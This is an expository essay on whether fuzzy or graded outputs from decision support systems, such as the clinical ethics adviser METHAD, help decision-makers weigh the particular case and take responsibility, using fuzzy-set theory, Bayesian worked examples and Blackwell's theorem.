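# Do Fuzzy Outputs Help Decision-Makers Weigh the Particular Case and Take Responsibility?

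## What fuzzy outputs are and what is claimed for them

A decision support system is software that informs or advises the person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use these systems to propose diagnoses and drug doses, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to rank cases by risk. Many show the user a single recommended action or a plain yes or no. Some designers and ethicists think this is a mistake when a decision depends on values or on the details of the individual case. They would prefer a graded, hedged or open answer, which they think would lead users to consider what the software could not take into account and to treat the decision as their own.

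In an invented case, an 81-year-old man with moderate dementia is in hospital with pneumonia, and his breathing is getting worse. The doctor on duty can move him to intensive care, where a ventilator would take over his breathing, or keep him on the ward with oxygen and antibiotics and see how he does. He has left no written instructions. The doctor enters the patient's age, diagnosis, laboratory values, prognosis and ability to consent into the hospital's advisory tool. Depending on how its makers designed the display, the tool could show "treat"; "0.55 in favour"; "treat or wait"; "leaning towards treatment"; or a list of reasons on each side, with no conclusion.

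"Treat" is a crisp recommendation, an output that names one action with no degree attached. The other four are fuzzy outputs in the broad sense that they do not simply name one action. "0.55 in favour" is a graded score, a number on a scale (here 0 to 1) for how strongly the output favours an action or how likely an outcome is. "Treat or wait" is a set of options. Statisticians call such a set a prediction set if they build it to contain the true answer at a stated rate, say 95% of the time. This requires that there be a true answer, as there usually is for a diagnosis but may not be for a moral choice. "Leaning towards treatment" is a verbal hedge, uncertainty put into words. The list of reasons is evidence without a recommendation.

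These forms leave different amounts of work to the doctor. The score and the hedge both point weakly towards the ventilator. "Treat or wait" gives her two unranked options, and the list of reasons leaves her to work out the options herself. A graded score can also be fuzzy in form but quite firm in content, since few people would take 0.97 as a reason to think again. So a finding about one form may not hold for another.

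### Fuzzy sets, and why a degree is not a probability

The word "fuzzy" comes from mathematics. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, defined a fuzzy set as "a class of objects with a continuum of grades of membership". In ordinary set theory an object is either in a set or out of it. "Patients over 80" works that way. "Patients with a high fever" does not, because no single temperature marks the point where a high fever begins. Zadeh's device was a membership function, a rule that assigns each object a number from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs. For high fever, one such function of the temperature T in degrees Celsius would be:

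- μ(T) = 0 if T is 37.5 or below
- μ(T) = (T − 37.5) / 2 if T lies between 37.5 and 39.5
- μ(T) = 1 if T is 39.5 or above

A patient at 38.0 degrees then has a high fever to degree 0.25, a patient at 38.5 to degree 0.5, and a patient at 39.1 to degree 0.8. A crisp cut-off at 38.5 would put patients at 38.4 and 38.6 in different classes and patients at 38.6 and 41 in the same one. Another doctor might defend different end points for the function.

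A degree of membership of 0.8 describes how well a vague word fits a known fact, such as a thermometer reading of 39.1. It is not an 80% chance, because the reading is not in doubt. A probability describes uncertainty about a fact, and it goes to 0 or 1 once the fact is known. Probabilities, unlike degrees of membership, can also be checked against outcomes. If a tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of recovery, about 80 should recover.

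Degrees of membership also follow different arithmetic from probabilities. In Zadeh's scheme, the degree to which something is *not* in a set is 1 minus its degree of membership, and the degree to which it belongs to two sets at once is the smaller of its degrees of membership in each. The patient at 38.5 degrees therefore has a high fever to degree 0.5, lacks one to degree 0.5, and both has and lacks one to degree 0.5, whereas the probability that a statement and its denial are both true is always zero.

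The doctor could see 0.55 on the screen with either meaning, and the difference matters for her decision. If 0.55 is the probability that her patient survives on the ventilator, and his chance on the ward is 0.10, then as far as survival goes she has a strong reason to ventilate. If 0.55 is instead the degree to which the whole case supports ventilating him, with burdens and wishes already weighed in, then the case is close to a tie.

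Fuzzy logic, the method of reasoning with such degrees, does not always produce a fuzzy output. Fifteen years after his paper, Zadeh listed uses from industrial process control to medical diagnosis. A controller needs a definite value, because a pump cannot run at "somewhat lower". Most fuzzy systems therefore end with defuzzification, the step that turns a fuzzy result into one definite value or action. For example, a pump might deliver norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, under two rules: if the pressure is low, raise the dose by 2 units; if it is adequate, lower the dose by 1 unit. A patient's pressure is low to degree 0.3 and adequate to degree 0.7. A common method takes the weighted average, (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × −1) / (0.3 + 0.7) = −0.1, and the pump lowers the dose by 0.1 units. Nobody at the bedside needs to see the 0.3 or the 0.7. These numbers are made up, but *Can fuzzy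 logic make things more clear?*, a commentary in the journal *Critical Care*, discusses a study in which Merouani and colleagues used fuzzy logic in a closed loop to wean patients with sepsis off norepinephrine.

Graded advice from software can be reduced to a yes or no in the same way. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) presented METHAD, an experimental adviser on clinical ethics cases that uses fuzzy methods and returns a score from 0 to 1. To compare its scores with ethicists' verdicts, they counted every score of 0.5 or more as approval, so a score of 0.55 in favour of treatment became "treat".

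Conversely, a chatbot contains no fuzzy logic in Zadeh's sense but may still produce a fuzzy output, such as a list of considerations with no conclusion. The form of an answer is also different from how well a user can trace the way it was reached. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, counts fuzzy inference systems among the inherently explainable methods. That is a merit of how the systems work, and they would keep it even if the screen showed only "treat".

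### What the tool does not take in

The night before, the man with pneumonia pulled off his oxygen mask and told a nurse he had had enough. The tool has no field for this. It is a context-specific factor, meaning a fact about the particular case that bears on the decision but that the system does not take in.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, examined the AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system for sepsis. Every four hours, it uses 48 features of the electronic patient record to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Some of the fluid a patient loses is never entered in that record, so the software could recommend more fluid for a patient who any doctor can see is already waterlogged. The paper also describes a doctor who disregards a wildly abnormal blood result because she suspects a sampling error, when the software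 has only the result and no grounds for distrusting it.

What counts as context-specific depends on the tool. If the makers add a field for remarks to the night nurse, those remarks are no longer context-specific. But the makers cannot keep adding fields forever. Meier and colleagues settled on twenty inputs per case because a longer form would burden users and a shorter one would yield generic advice. They conceded that special circumstances might call for other inputs.

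Much of the research on advice measures over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. Neither directly measures attention to the particular case. A doctor can avoid both errors without weighing the case, either by following correct advice without opening the nurse's notes or by overriding wrong advice because she dislikes computers.

### Assuming responsibility, and being held responsible

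The doctor assumes responsibility for a decision by treating it as her own and being ready to give reasons for it, and no one else can do this for her. Moral blame comes from other people, as when the patient's daughter holds her at fault for his death. A court imposes legal liability. Institutional accountability is a duty to answer to an employer or a professional body, and a hospital can assign it to whoever signs the chart, whatever that person feels about the decision. Habli and colleagues note that moral accountability and legal liability can each exist without the other. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, distinguish causal, moral and legal responsibility, and argue that clinical decision support diffuses all three, making several agents candidates for each.

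Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, which Habli and colleagues trace to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person had control over the decision or action; losing control excuses her unless she lost it through recklessness. The knowledge (or epistemic) condition requires that she understood well enough what she was doing and what would probably follow; ignorance excuses her unless it came from negligence. A doctor who can accept or reject a tool's advice meets both conditions for her final choice but not for the advice itself, since she cannot control the calculation and often cannot see how it produced the result.

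A hiring case devised by Baum and colleagues, and discussed in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), shows that whether someone is responsible depends on the sense of "responsible". Herbert rejects April's application because an accredited system advised him to. The system is biased against Black female applicants, but Herbert justifiably believes that it is not. He controlled the rejection, but he was unaware of the bias through no negligence of his own, which is a good excuse against blame for discriminating. His employer may still demand an account from him, and a court may still find the company liable. Herbert has not assumed responsibility if all he can tell April is that the system advised against her.

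Sincerity may not be enough, though. *Owning Decisions* (2024) treats responsibility as attributability, meaning that a decision belongs to a person when it expresses that person's own value judgements. The article warns that even software that only informs can build value judgements into its output. The man's doctor could sincerely declare that the decision was hers even though the tool had determined the balance between a longer life and a more comfortable one. A bare list of reasons could influence her in the same way through what its makers left out.

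Fuzzy outputs hardly change the doctor's formal position. An open answer obliges her to choose, but she also had the final choice when the output was "treat". And "0.55 in favour" gives her no more insight into the calculation than "treat" does. If fuzzy outputs help people take responsibility, they probably do so by changing how people think and feel about the choice.

### One argument, two claims

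Proponents claim that fuzzy outputs help decision-makers weigh the context of the particular case and take responsibility for their decisions. In both claims, the comparison is with a crisp recommendation from the same tool on the same cases.

*The context claim:* people who receive a fuzzy output take more account of context-specific factors than people who receive a crisp recommendation.

*The responsibility claim:* people who receive a fuzzy output are more likely to assume responsibility for the decision.

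An experiment could test the context claim with the case of the man with pneumonia. Half the doctors would see "treat" and half would see "0.55 in favour". Within each half, some would get a file containing the nurse's note and some would get a file without it. Suppose that without the note, 20% of doctors decide against the ventilator whichever display they saw, and that with the note, 40% of those shown "treat" and 60% of those shown the score decide against it. That pattern would support the claim, because the score made a difference only when there was something to notice. If the score raised refusals by 20 points with or without the note, it would only have made doctors less willing to follow the tool, and some would now be rejecting good advice. Finding no difference between the displays would count against the claim, as would signs that doctors read 0.55 as "treat". Longer deliberation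 or lower confidence would be weak evidence, since a doctor can hesitate without opening the file.

The claim that fuzzy outputs help decision-makers take responsibility needs other evidence. Researchers could ask the doctors afterwards whose decision it was and why they made it, preferably after some have learned that their patient died. The claim would gain support if doctors who saw the score gave their own reasons more often, and pointed to the tool less often, than the other doctors did. Similar answers from the two groups would count against it, as would doctors using the score as a new excuse by saying that even the computer was undecided. Blame from onlookers doesn't show that a doctor has taken responsibility, and neither does her signature on a form the hospital requires her to sign.

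Either claim could be true without the other. A doctor might weigh the nurse's note with care and then write in the chart that she acted in line with the score. Another might order the ventilator without reading the note and defend the order as entirely her own. There is still some reason to expect a link. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of software for selecting job applicants, suggests that people who share a task with such a system may feel less responsible for the outcome and so put in less effort. It hypothesizes that making people aware of their responsibility improves their decisions. On this account, feeling responsible leads people to pay attention, whereas proponents of fuzzy outputs tend to assume that an open answer produces both.

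### Who has made the claim

Fuzzy outputs are well suited to clinical ethics. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024), a survey of German physicians, describes hospital ethics support as a field known for nonbinary decisions, and connects the reluctance to automate them with their high responsibility and the contextual factors of each case. Earlier, in *Fuzzy Logic in Health Care Settings*, the chaplain Voss had proposed Zadeh's fuzzy logic as a support for value-laden choices, such as the euthanasia questions that hospital staff faced after Hurricane Katrina.

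For the fullest survey of that debate, *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases in September 2022 and analysed the reasons for and against in 44 publications, only one of which rested on empirical research. The article discusses the most prominent reasons and leaves the complete list to a supplementary file. It does not discuss the idea that a graded or open answer makes clinicians consider the particular case or take responsibility for the decision. METHAD's scale from 0 to 1 appears only as a description in a table of tools.

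The reasons closest to an argument for fuzzy outputs are objections to using AI at all. Benzinger and colleagues credit Biller-Andorno and Biller with the point that algorithms still handle context poorly and can be unreliable in individual cases, and Gundersen and Bærøe with a worry about accountability. Both points could be used to argue for fuzzy outputs, but neither concerns the form of the answer. This gap is understandable, because the case for fuzzy outputs is about how people and machines interact, and Benzinger and colleagues found almost nothing on that in the literature.

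Half of the argument appears in the paper that introduced METHAD. Meier and colleagues defended using a score instead of a yes or no partly by arguing that it flags borderline cases that may need greater scrutiny. This is a modest version of the context claim, since a score of 0.97 would not flag a case, however much the tool had missed about it. Meier and colleagues did not claim that the score would make clinicians take responsibility.

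In a reply to that paper, *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) come closer to the responsibility claim. They want such software to aid decisions, not replace them. Suppose the tool displays the weights it gave to the patient's autonomy and welfare, and an ethics committee rejects its advice. The committee can then see where it disagrees and has to work out why welfare, say, should count for more in this case. Being ready to give such reasons is a large part of taking responsibility. But this benefit comes from displaying the weights, and the committee would get it just as well if they appeared beside a crisp "treat". For hard cases, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also suggest a conditional output, which would advise stopping treatment if certain factors carry weight and continuing if others do. This is a fuzzy output in the full sense,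 because the user has to decide which factors matter before it yields any advice.

Both claims appear together in work on the design of medical software. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2019), in *Programmed Inefficiencies in DSS-Supported Human Decision Making*, described DataWise, a medical system that shows qualitative visualisations instead of "precise, but possibly misleading, indications" to make it harder for doctors to rely on the software. Cabitza and Natali (2022), in *Open, multiple, adjunct. Decision support at the time of relational AI*, developed this into a general approach, proposing that advice should be multiple, cautious and vague. Multiple advice offers several classes with confidence scores, or the conflicting outputs of rival models. A cautious system abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. Vague advice gives a set of answers that very probably contains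 the right one, to make expert users reflect. They argue that this deliberate friction provokes critical thinking and fosters a sense of personal responsibility.

Cabitza and Natali state the whole argument most clearly, but their paper is a design manifesto and reports no experiment of its own. Besides vague answers, it recommends slower responses, questions put to the user, and a rule that people record their own decision before they see the machine's. If a hospital adopted all of these and its doctors became more thoughtful, the vague answers might have contributed nothing. Cabitza and Natali also caution that friction can make a system feel less usable, and so keep people from adopting it.

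METHAD's lead author, Meier, has since argued nearly the opposite. In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (2026), he compares METHAD with chatbots, which often list arguments and leave users to draw their own conclusions. He grants that such lists can help, but he sees an advantage in METHAD's decimal score, which he calls a definitive recommendation. In some situations, he writes, "a definitive answer is exactly what is required". His ideal tool would give a precise numerical judgement and a verbal justification for it.

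## The argument step by step, with the objections to each step

Proponents of fuzzy outputs rarely spell out how the form of an answer is supposed to change what people do with it. The argument needs five premises:

1. The system omits facts that matter to the decision.
2. A crisp recommendation discourages people from looking for those facts.
3. A fuzzy output leaves the choice open.
4. People fill the gap with relevant facts and not with habit or prejudice.
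5. Whoever fills the gap has made the decision, and so assumes responsibility for it.

The context claim needs premises 1 to 4. The responsibility claim does not need premise 4, since a doctor can take responsibility for a decision she made out of prejudice.

### What the tool omits

Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, give the fullest defence of the first premise. Analysts design decision tools for generic cases and rely on regularity. Software for planning delivery routes, for example, usually minimises distance or time, and seldom allows for where the driver would like to stop for lunch. A transport manager who knows the drivers also knows the exceptions and borderline cases. Bellenguez and colleagues liken this knowledge to Aristotle's practical wisdom. It comes from repeated experience, and the manager can't turn all of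 it into rules, so consulting her would help the analysts but wouldn't give them everything she knows.

People also leave things out. *Context factors in clinical decision-making* describes clinical decisions as dependent on context, including the patient's history and preferences, but treats this complexity as a reason to use software that pulls the information together. A tired doctor may overlook more of the record than the tool does, and a newer system that reads free text could use a nurse's note that an older one had no field for. But the premise is only that the user can learn some relevant fact that the tool lacks, and a nurse doesn't write down everything she sees. How often such facts would change the right decision is an open question, though it is probably seldom for reading a scan and often for decisions about life support.

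### Whether "treat" stops people looking

According to Bellenguez and colleagues, recommendations designed to save time steer people towards a certain type of decision without much questioning, and standard forms make it awkward to make exceptions. They expect this to lead over the years to "ethical deskilling", in which experienced staff lose the ability to analyse a case in detail on their own and newcomers never acquire it. They postulate this effect but do not measure it.

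Even if "treat" does stop people looking, the patients may be better off. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who forms a view, sees the machine's advice and then accepts or rejects it. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases, the tool is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. Then only the tool is right in 27% of cases, and only the doctor in 7%. If she always follows the tool, she will be right 90% of the time. If she instead rejects one in five of the correct recommendations that contradict her, she loses 5.4 percentage points. To make up that loss, she has to reject more than three quarters of the wrong recommendations that contradict her. Few people can tell good advice from bad that well. In the paper's model too, readily accepting a more accurate machine's advice can help even when people judge the advice poorly.

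Proponents can answer that these are averages over all cases. When a doctor has information that the tool lacks, the tool's 90% is the wrong figure to use. This is a fair reply, but it holds only if she can recognise such cases. If she can't, a display that encourages her to second-guess everything will do more harm than good.

### Whether a fuzzy output leaves the choice open

The philosopher Ausín, who applies fuzzy logic to bioethics, wants graded answers for a reason that does not depend on psychology. He defends a "principle of gradualism", on which everything is a matter of degree, against the principle of bivalence, on which every statement is either true or false. The terms used in debates about euthanasia, abortion or embryo research have borderline cases, and an all-or-nothing verdict draws a sharp line where the differences are gradual. Ausín thinks this is unfair as well as inaccurate,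 because similar situations deserve similar treatment in ethics and law. With a cut-off at 0.5, patients who score 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite recommendations, but a doctor who sees the scores can tell that the cases are almost alike.

The doctor still has to either ventilate each patient or not, so she has to draw a sharp line even when the output is fuzzy. Ausín's point is strongest where the action comes in degrees. For instance, the doctor could ventilate the man with pneumonia for two days and then review the decision.

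Hofmann (2021), in *Vagueness in Medicine*, seems to take the opposite view. He defines vagueness by the existence of borderline cases and thinks it helps explain overdiagnosis, underdiagnosis and the spread of medicine into ordinary life. One of his examples is ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells in the breast that do not necessarily invade surrounding tissue. A vague definition of cancer lets such precursors count as cancer, which is why some specialists want to rename the condition. Hofmann argues that reducing vagueness where possible would improve clinical decisions, though he acknowledges that other writers would accept or even praise it.

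Ausín objects to drawing sharp lines through things that vary by degree, and Hofmann objects to unclear concepts and uncertain knowledge. A well-founded score could partly satisfy both, because it states a matter of degree exactly. A verbal hedge such as "treat or wait" is harder to defend against Hofmann, because it could express any of the four kinds of uncertainty he distinguishes: risk, where doctors know the possible outcomes and their chances; fundamental uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but not the chances; ignorance of factors that nobody has thought of; and indeterminacy about how to classify things, such as what counts as a benefit. The doctor should respond to each kind differently, since more data might reveal an unknown chance but could not settle what counts as a benefit.

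Users may also treat a decision as already made when the display leaves it to them. The philosopher Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, points out that a judge or loan officer who receives a statistical prediction can treat it as settling the matter, ignore it, or do something in between. In *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians’ understanding of risk and uncertainty*, one general practitioner worried about a patient who scores five on NEWS2, a scale that flags patients whose vital signs suggest they are getting worse, and later turns out to have sepsis. Anyone who reviewed the case would ask about the score. Formally, the score leaves the decision to the doctor, but a doctor with this worry may feel that only one choice is safe.

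A fuzzy output is also not the only way to leave a choice open. *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Technology-Assisted Care in Neurodegenerative Disease* suggests making machine recommendations explicitly non-binding, which would leave the doctor as free as a score does. Any advantage of the score must therefore come from the information it gives her.

### A worked example

Suppose the tool in the pneumonia case is calibrated, so 55% of the patients it scores at 0.55 benefit from the ventilator. "Benefit" here means an outcome the hospital can check, such as going home alive. The doctor thinks a failed attempt is as bad as a missed chance, so she will ventilate if the patient is more likely than not to benefit.

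The man's daughter then mentions that he had hardly left his bed in the month before he fell ill. The tool has no field for this. Suppose this history is three times as common among patients who don't benefit from the ventilator as among those who do. By Bayes' rule, the doctor should divide the odds of benefit by three.

- *If she sees the score:* the odds are 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22. Dividing by three gives 0.41, which is a probability of 0.41 / 1.41 = 0.29. She withholds the ventilator.
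- *If she sees only "treat":* she knows that patients with this recommendation benefit 80% of the time on average, so the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Dividing by three gives 1.33, a probability of 0.57. She ventilates.

In both cases she noticed the fact and reasoned correctly from what she had. The crisp output hid how close the case was, so the fact could not change her decision. The score can therefore help her use context even if crisp recommendations don't discourage anyone from looking for it.

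The calculation assumes that the fact and the score are independent given the outcome, meaning that among patients who benefit, those who had been bedridden score no lower than the others, and the same holds among patients who do not. This may well be false, because a month in bed wastes the muscles and may affect laboratory values that the tool has already used. Suppose that, among patients with the same score, having been bedridden is only 1.2 times as common in those who do not benefit as in those who do. The odds then fall from 1.22 to 1.02, the probability stays just above one half, and she should ventilate. If she divides the odds by three anyway, she counts the same evidence twice.

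Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and model its effects. When the person and the machine draw on mostly different evidence, advice helps even people who make the mistake. With moderate overlap, a weak system makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. With large overlap, giving them the advice is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the machine should decide alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a related result for forecasters who want a guaranteed improvement: the more their information overlaps with the machine's, the better the machine and the worse the forecasters must be before its signal is worth using.

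Now suppose the makers replace the score with the same hedge for every patient, "the evidence is mixed; consider the patient as a whole". Because the hedge never varies, the doctor learns nothing from it about whether the ventilator would help, and she has to start from the overall rate of benefit. If half of all patients benefit, the odds are 1, and the daughter's remark lowers them to 0.33, a probability of 0.25.

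This happens to give the same decision as the score did, but only for this man. Suppose that of every eight patients marked "treat", three score 0.55 and five score 0.95, which gives the average of 0.8. Suppose also that 20% of those who benefit had been bedridden, and 60% of those who do not. Of 800 patients marked "treat", 224 will then have been bedridden, and the doctor's decisions about them depend on what she sees:

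| Display | Bedridden patient scored 0.55 | Bedridden patient scored 0.95 | Right decisions out of 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | 0.29, withhold | 0.86, ventilate | 176 |
| "Treat" | 0.57, ventilate | 0.57, ventilate | 128 |
| The same hedge for everyone | 0.25, withhold | 0.25, withhold | 96 |

So a fuzzy output can carry more or less information than a crisp one. Even a hedged phrase can be informative. If the makers use "leaning towards treatment" only for scores between 0.5 and 0.6, a doctor who knows this can do nearly as well with the phrase as with the number.

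Unlike the month in bed, the man's remark to the night nurse that he had had enough is little evidence of whether the ventilator would get him home, but good evidence of how bad a failed attempt would be. If the doctor concludes that failure would be three times as bad as a missed chance, she should ventilate only when the probability of benefit exceeds 0.75. A score of 0.55 is below that threshold, while the average of 0.8 behind "treat" is above it. The score again lets her use what she knows, but only if it is a probability. If 0.55 is a degree of support for treatment, like METHAD's score, she has no odds to update and no rule for how far a new fact should move it.

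### Blackwell's theorem

A theorem that the mathematician David Blackwell published in 1951 generalises the example. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, counts it among Blackwell's most consequential results. One signal is coarser than another if someone could produce it from the other without learning more about the patient, by merging some of the messages or adding random noise. "Treat" is coarser than the score, because anyone who has the score can replace every number from 0.5 upwards with the word. The theorem states that one signal is coarser than a second exactly when every ideal reasoner does at least as well on average with the second, whatever her prior beliefs and whatever is at stake.

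Seeing the score cannot hurt a doctor, because she can always ignore the detail and act as if she had seen only "treat". *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) puts this idea in terms of spread, saying that any decision-maker should prefer the more spread-out of two sets of well-calibrated judgements with the same average. Splitting the 0.8 behind "treat" into 0.55 and 0.95 spreads the judgements out in this way.

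The other half of the theorem covers signals that cannot be ranked. Suppose a tool prints "unclear" for all scores from 0.3 to 0.7 and a firm recommendation outside that range. Unlike a plain yes or no, it separates borderline cases from clear ones, but it gives 0.35 and 0.65 the same label, and a plain yes or no would distinguish them. Neither display is coarser than the other, so each will serve some decisions better.

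An ideal reasoner never gains from a coarser signal. Any benefit from a hedge or a missing recommendation must therefore come from how real people behave, because they have little time, trust numbers too much or too little, and make mistakes with odds. Proponents can accept this, since their argument was about human behaviour. Amin and colleagues show that Blackwell's conclusion can fail for people who double-count evidence, because informative advice may make their decisions worse. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, novices learned to judge their own certainty better from a model's overcautious probabilities than from corrected ones, although an ideal reasoner who knew how the two were related could have converted one into the other.

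But the theorem does shift the burden of proof to anyone who wants to coarsen a display, who now needs evidence that its users do better with less information. It also supports some proponents of fuzzy outputs over others, since it ranks a calibrated score above most hedges as well as above "treat". It has no bearing on whether people take responsibility.

### What people put into the gap

With an open answer, the user has to decide which facts to consider. Proponents have to trust her to know. They have some reason to if she is an experienced professional, because the practical wisdom that Bellenguez and colleagues describe is largely the ability to recognise when a case is an exception.

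Prejudice enters the calculation in the same way as knowledge. Suppose the doctor wrongly believes that patients who speak the local language badly are three times as common among the failures as among the successes. If such a patient scores 0.55, she lowers her estimate to 0.29 and withholds a ventilator that would more likely than not have helped him. Had she seen only "treat", her estimate would have been 0.57 and he would have got the ventilator. The crisp output makes her less responsive to her prejudice, just as it made her less responsive to a relevant fact in the earlier case. The nearer a score is to her threshold, the weaker the prejudice needed to change her decision.

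Tools have prejudices too. Chang notes that systems trained on human data reproduce human bigotry. A user who is left to choose might correct for that, but only if they already know about the bias, because a biased tool gives biased scores as well as biased recommendations.

Bellenguez and colleagues are sympathetic to practical wisdom, but they concede much of this. They write that any mechanism that gives decision-makers more control raises the risk that they will apply criteria other than those the designers intended, and that relying on individual responsibility alone invites undesirable effects. They also doubt that the argument extends to the general public, because people who use a route planner or a university admissions platform usually have no professional experience or code of ethics to draw on.

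A hospital could ask the doctor to write down which facts influenced her, which would make prejudice easier to spot. But it could do the same with a crisp recommendation, so the written reasons would deserve much of the credit. This premise looks the weakest of the five, because it depends on who the user is and nothing in the form of the answer supports it.

### Hard choices

In the worked example, the ventilator would either help or not. Some choices may have no right answer even for someone who knows all the facts, and the argument for an open output is different in those cases.

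Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Chang's theory of hard choices. Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. The evidence for parity is the small-improvement argument. Someone who has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet may find neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, adding whipped cream to the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. Often it does not, even though the pie tastes better with cream than without, so the pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty. The ventilator and the ward could also be on a par, with the ventilator offering a chance of a longer life and the ward a calmer few days. A slightly better sedative would improve the ventilator option without settling the choice.

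Chang holds that when the reasons the world supplies run out in this way, a person can create a new one by committing herself to a feature of one of the options. Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices, because only people can make this commitment. Chang wants designers to build machines that detect hard choices and hand them back to people.

This is arguably the best philosophical support for an open answer, but it supports only some forms of it. An answer such as "treat or wait" fits better than a graded score, which doesn't work here. On a scale from 0 to 1, a tie is 0.5, and any small improvement to one side breaks it. When options are on a par, a small improvement to one doesn't settle which is better.

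Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that hard choices exist but objects to the proposal. A self-driving car that handed back every hard choice would defeat its own purpose, and people have long used, without complaint, software that cannot recognise hard choices. Listing several options is also not the same as recognising a hard choice. A common technique, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option that no other option beats on all counts, so it would keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, even though the choice between them is easy.

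Wang sketches a remedy, which he has not tested. The designers would give the system several defensible sets of weights for the competing values. In the pneumonia case, some sets would put more weight on length of life and others on comfort. The system would output "treat" if every set favoured the ventilator, and would say that the choice is hard if the sets disagreed. An open answer would then show that defensible weightings disagree about this patient, which a hedge given for every patient does not show.

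In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher questions whether people should always take such decisions back. He argues that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome, and that an advantage of autonomous machines is that they let people accept one. If he is right about some tragic choices, an output that makes the doctor take full responsibility for them does not obviously help her.

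### Who has decided

Chang's theory also offers the best defence of the last premise. If nothing outside a doctor settles the choice between comfort and length of life, and she commits herself to comfort, she can hardly say that the tool decided.

But people can choose without committing. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's own example of someone who drifts into a relationship with Harry. She intentionally chooses to be with him but never commits to making a life with him. A doctor can also drift, by clicking "ventilate" because a bed happens to be free. Wang adds that picking at random cuts the link between an agent's internal states and the choice, and so partly releases the agent from accountability. An open answer forces the doctor to select something but not to have a reason for it, and without a reason she has not assumed responsibility.

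Inthorn, Seising and Tabacchi (2015) argue in *Having the final say* that responsibility comes from the doctor's role and not from the form of the advice. Doctors must be able to overrule or ignore a system, because they are the ones who explain and justify decisions to patients. A doctor who carries out a machine's solution to an ethical problem remains responsible for doing so, and so needs to understand how the system reached it. Many clinicians seem to see their role similarly. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study, 10 of 11 health professionals said physicians should discuss the findings with patients and not follow the algorithm blindly.

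Inthorn and colleagues would use software mainly to train doctors, through simulations that show the long-term consequences of a choice. They also want it to prompt doctors to question the dilemma itself, for example by considering how they could have avoided it. Most fuzzy outputs don't do this. "0.55 in favour" and "treat or wait", for example, are both limited to the ventilator and the ward.

Users who have the final say may still be unsure who answers for a mistake. A clinician in *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system*, a study of a skin-cancer app, asked whether the blame for a missed melanoma would fall on the doctor or on the app's developer. Bellenguez and colleagues think that part of the responsibility does move to the analysts who design such tools. They decide what the software optimises, which data it uses and which alternatives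 the user sees, usually long before the case arises and without experience of the work. Users and analysts may then each assume that a problem is the other's responsibility.

A fuzzy output can leave some of these value judgements to the doctor. Every recommendation to treat depends on a threshold and, as Hofmann observes of diagnostic tests, where to set it depends on how bad one thinks a false alarm is compared with a missed case. When the tool shows a score instead, the doctor makes that judgement herself. But the analysts still choose what counts as benefit, which options go into the set and which reasons go on the list.

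Vague outputs can also shield the analysts from blame. If a tool gives each of a thousand patients a 0.55 probability of benefiting from treatment and only 300 benefit, the hospital can show that the analysts were wrong. If the tool prints "treat or wait" for all thousand, no outcome can show that it was wrong, and the doctor is held responsible for every death.

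## Advisory systems built on fuzzy logic

METHAD, the clinical ethics adviser that Meier and colleagues built, scores a proposed treatment from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour), using facts that a clinician enters in a form. It bases the score on three of the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in 1979 for doctors to weigh: beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), and respect for the patient's autonomy. It does not implement the fourth, justice in sharing out resources.

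Meier and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt at such an adviser. In 2006 Anderson, Anderson and Armen described a prototype for a single kind of dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a beneficial treatment and staff must accept the refusal or challenge it. Their program extracted logical rules from examples. Meier and colleagues rejected that method because its rules allow only true or false, and because the many interacting factors in a clinical case would require a long list of convoluted rules. They also rejected deep neural networks, which need far more examples than they could collect and are hard to inspect. They chose a fuzzy cognitive map, which needs few examples and has parts that a human can read.

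### How METHAD turns a case into a number

A fuzzy cognitive map is a network of named concepts, called nodes, connected by weighted arrows. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes hold facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult, and others stand for principles. When a node's value rises, a positive weight raises the value of the node it points to, and a negative weight lowers it. For example, a greater capacity to consent raises the value of the autonomy node, and a loss in quality of life lowers the value of the non-maleficence node.

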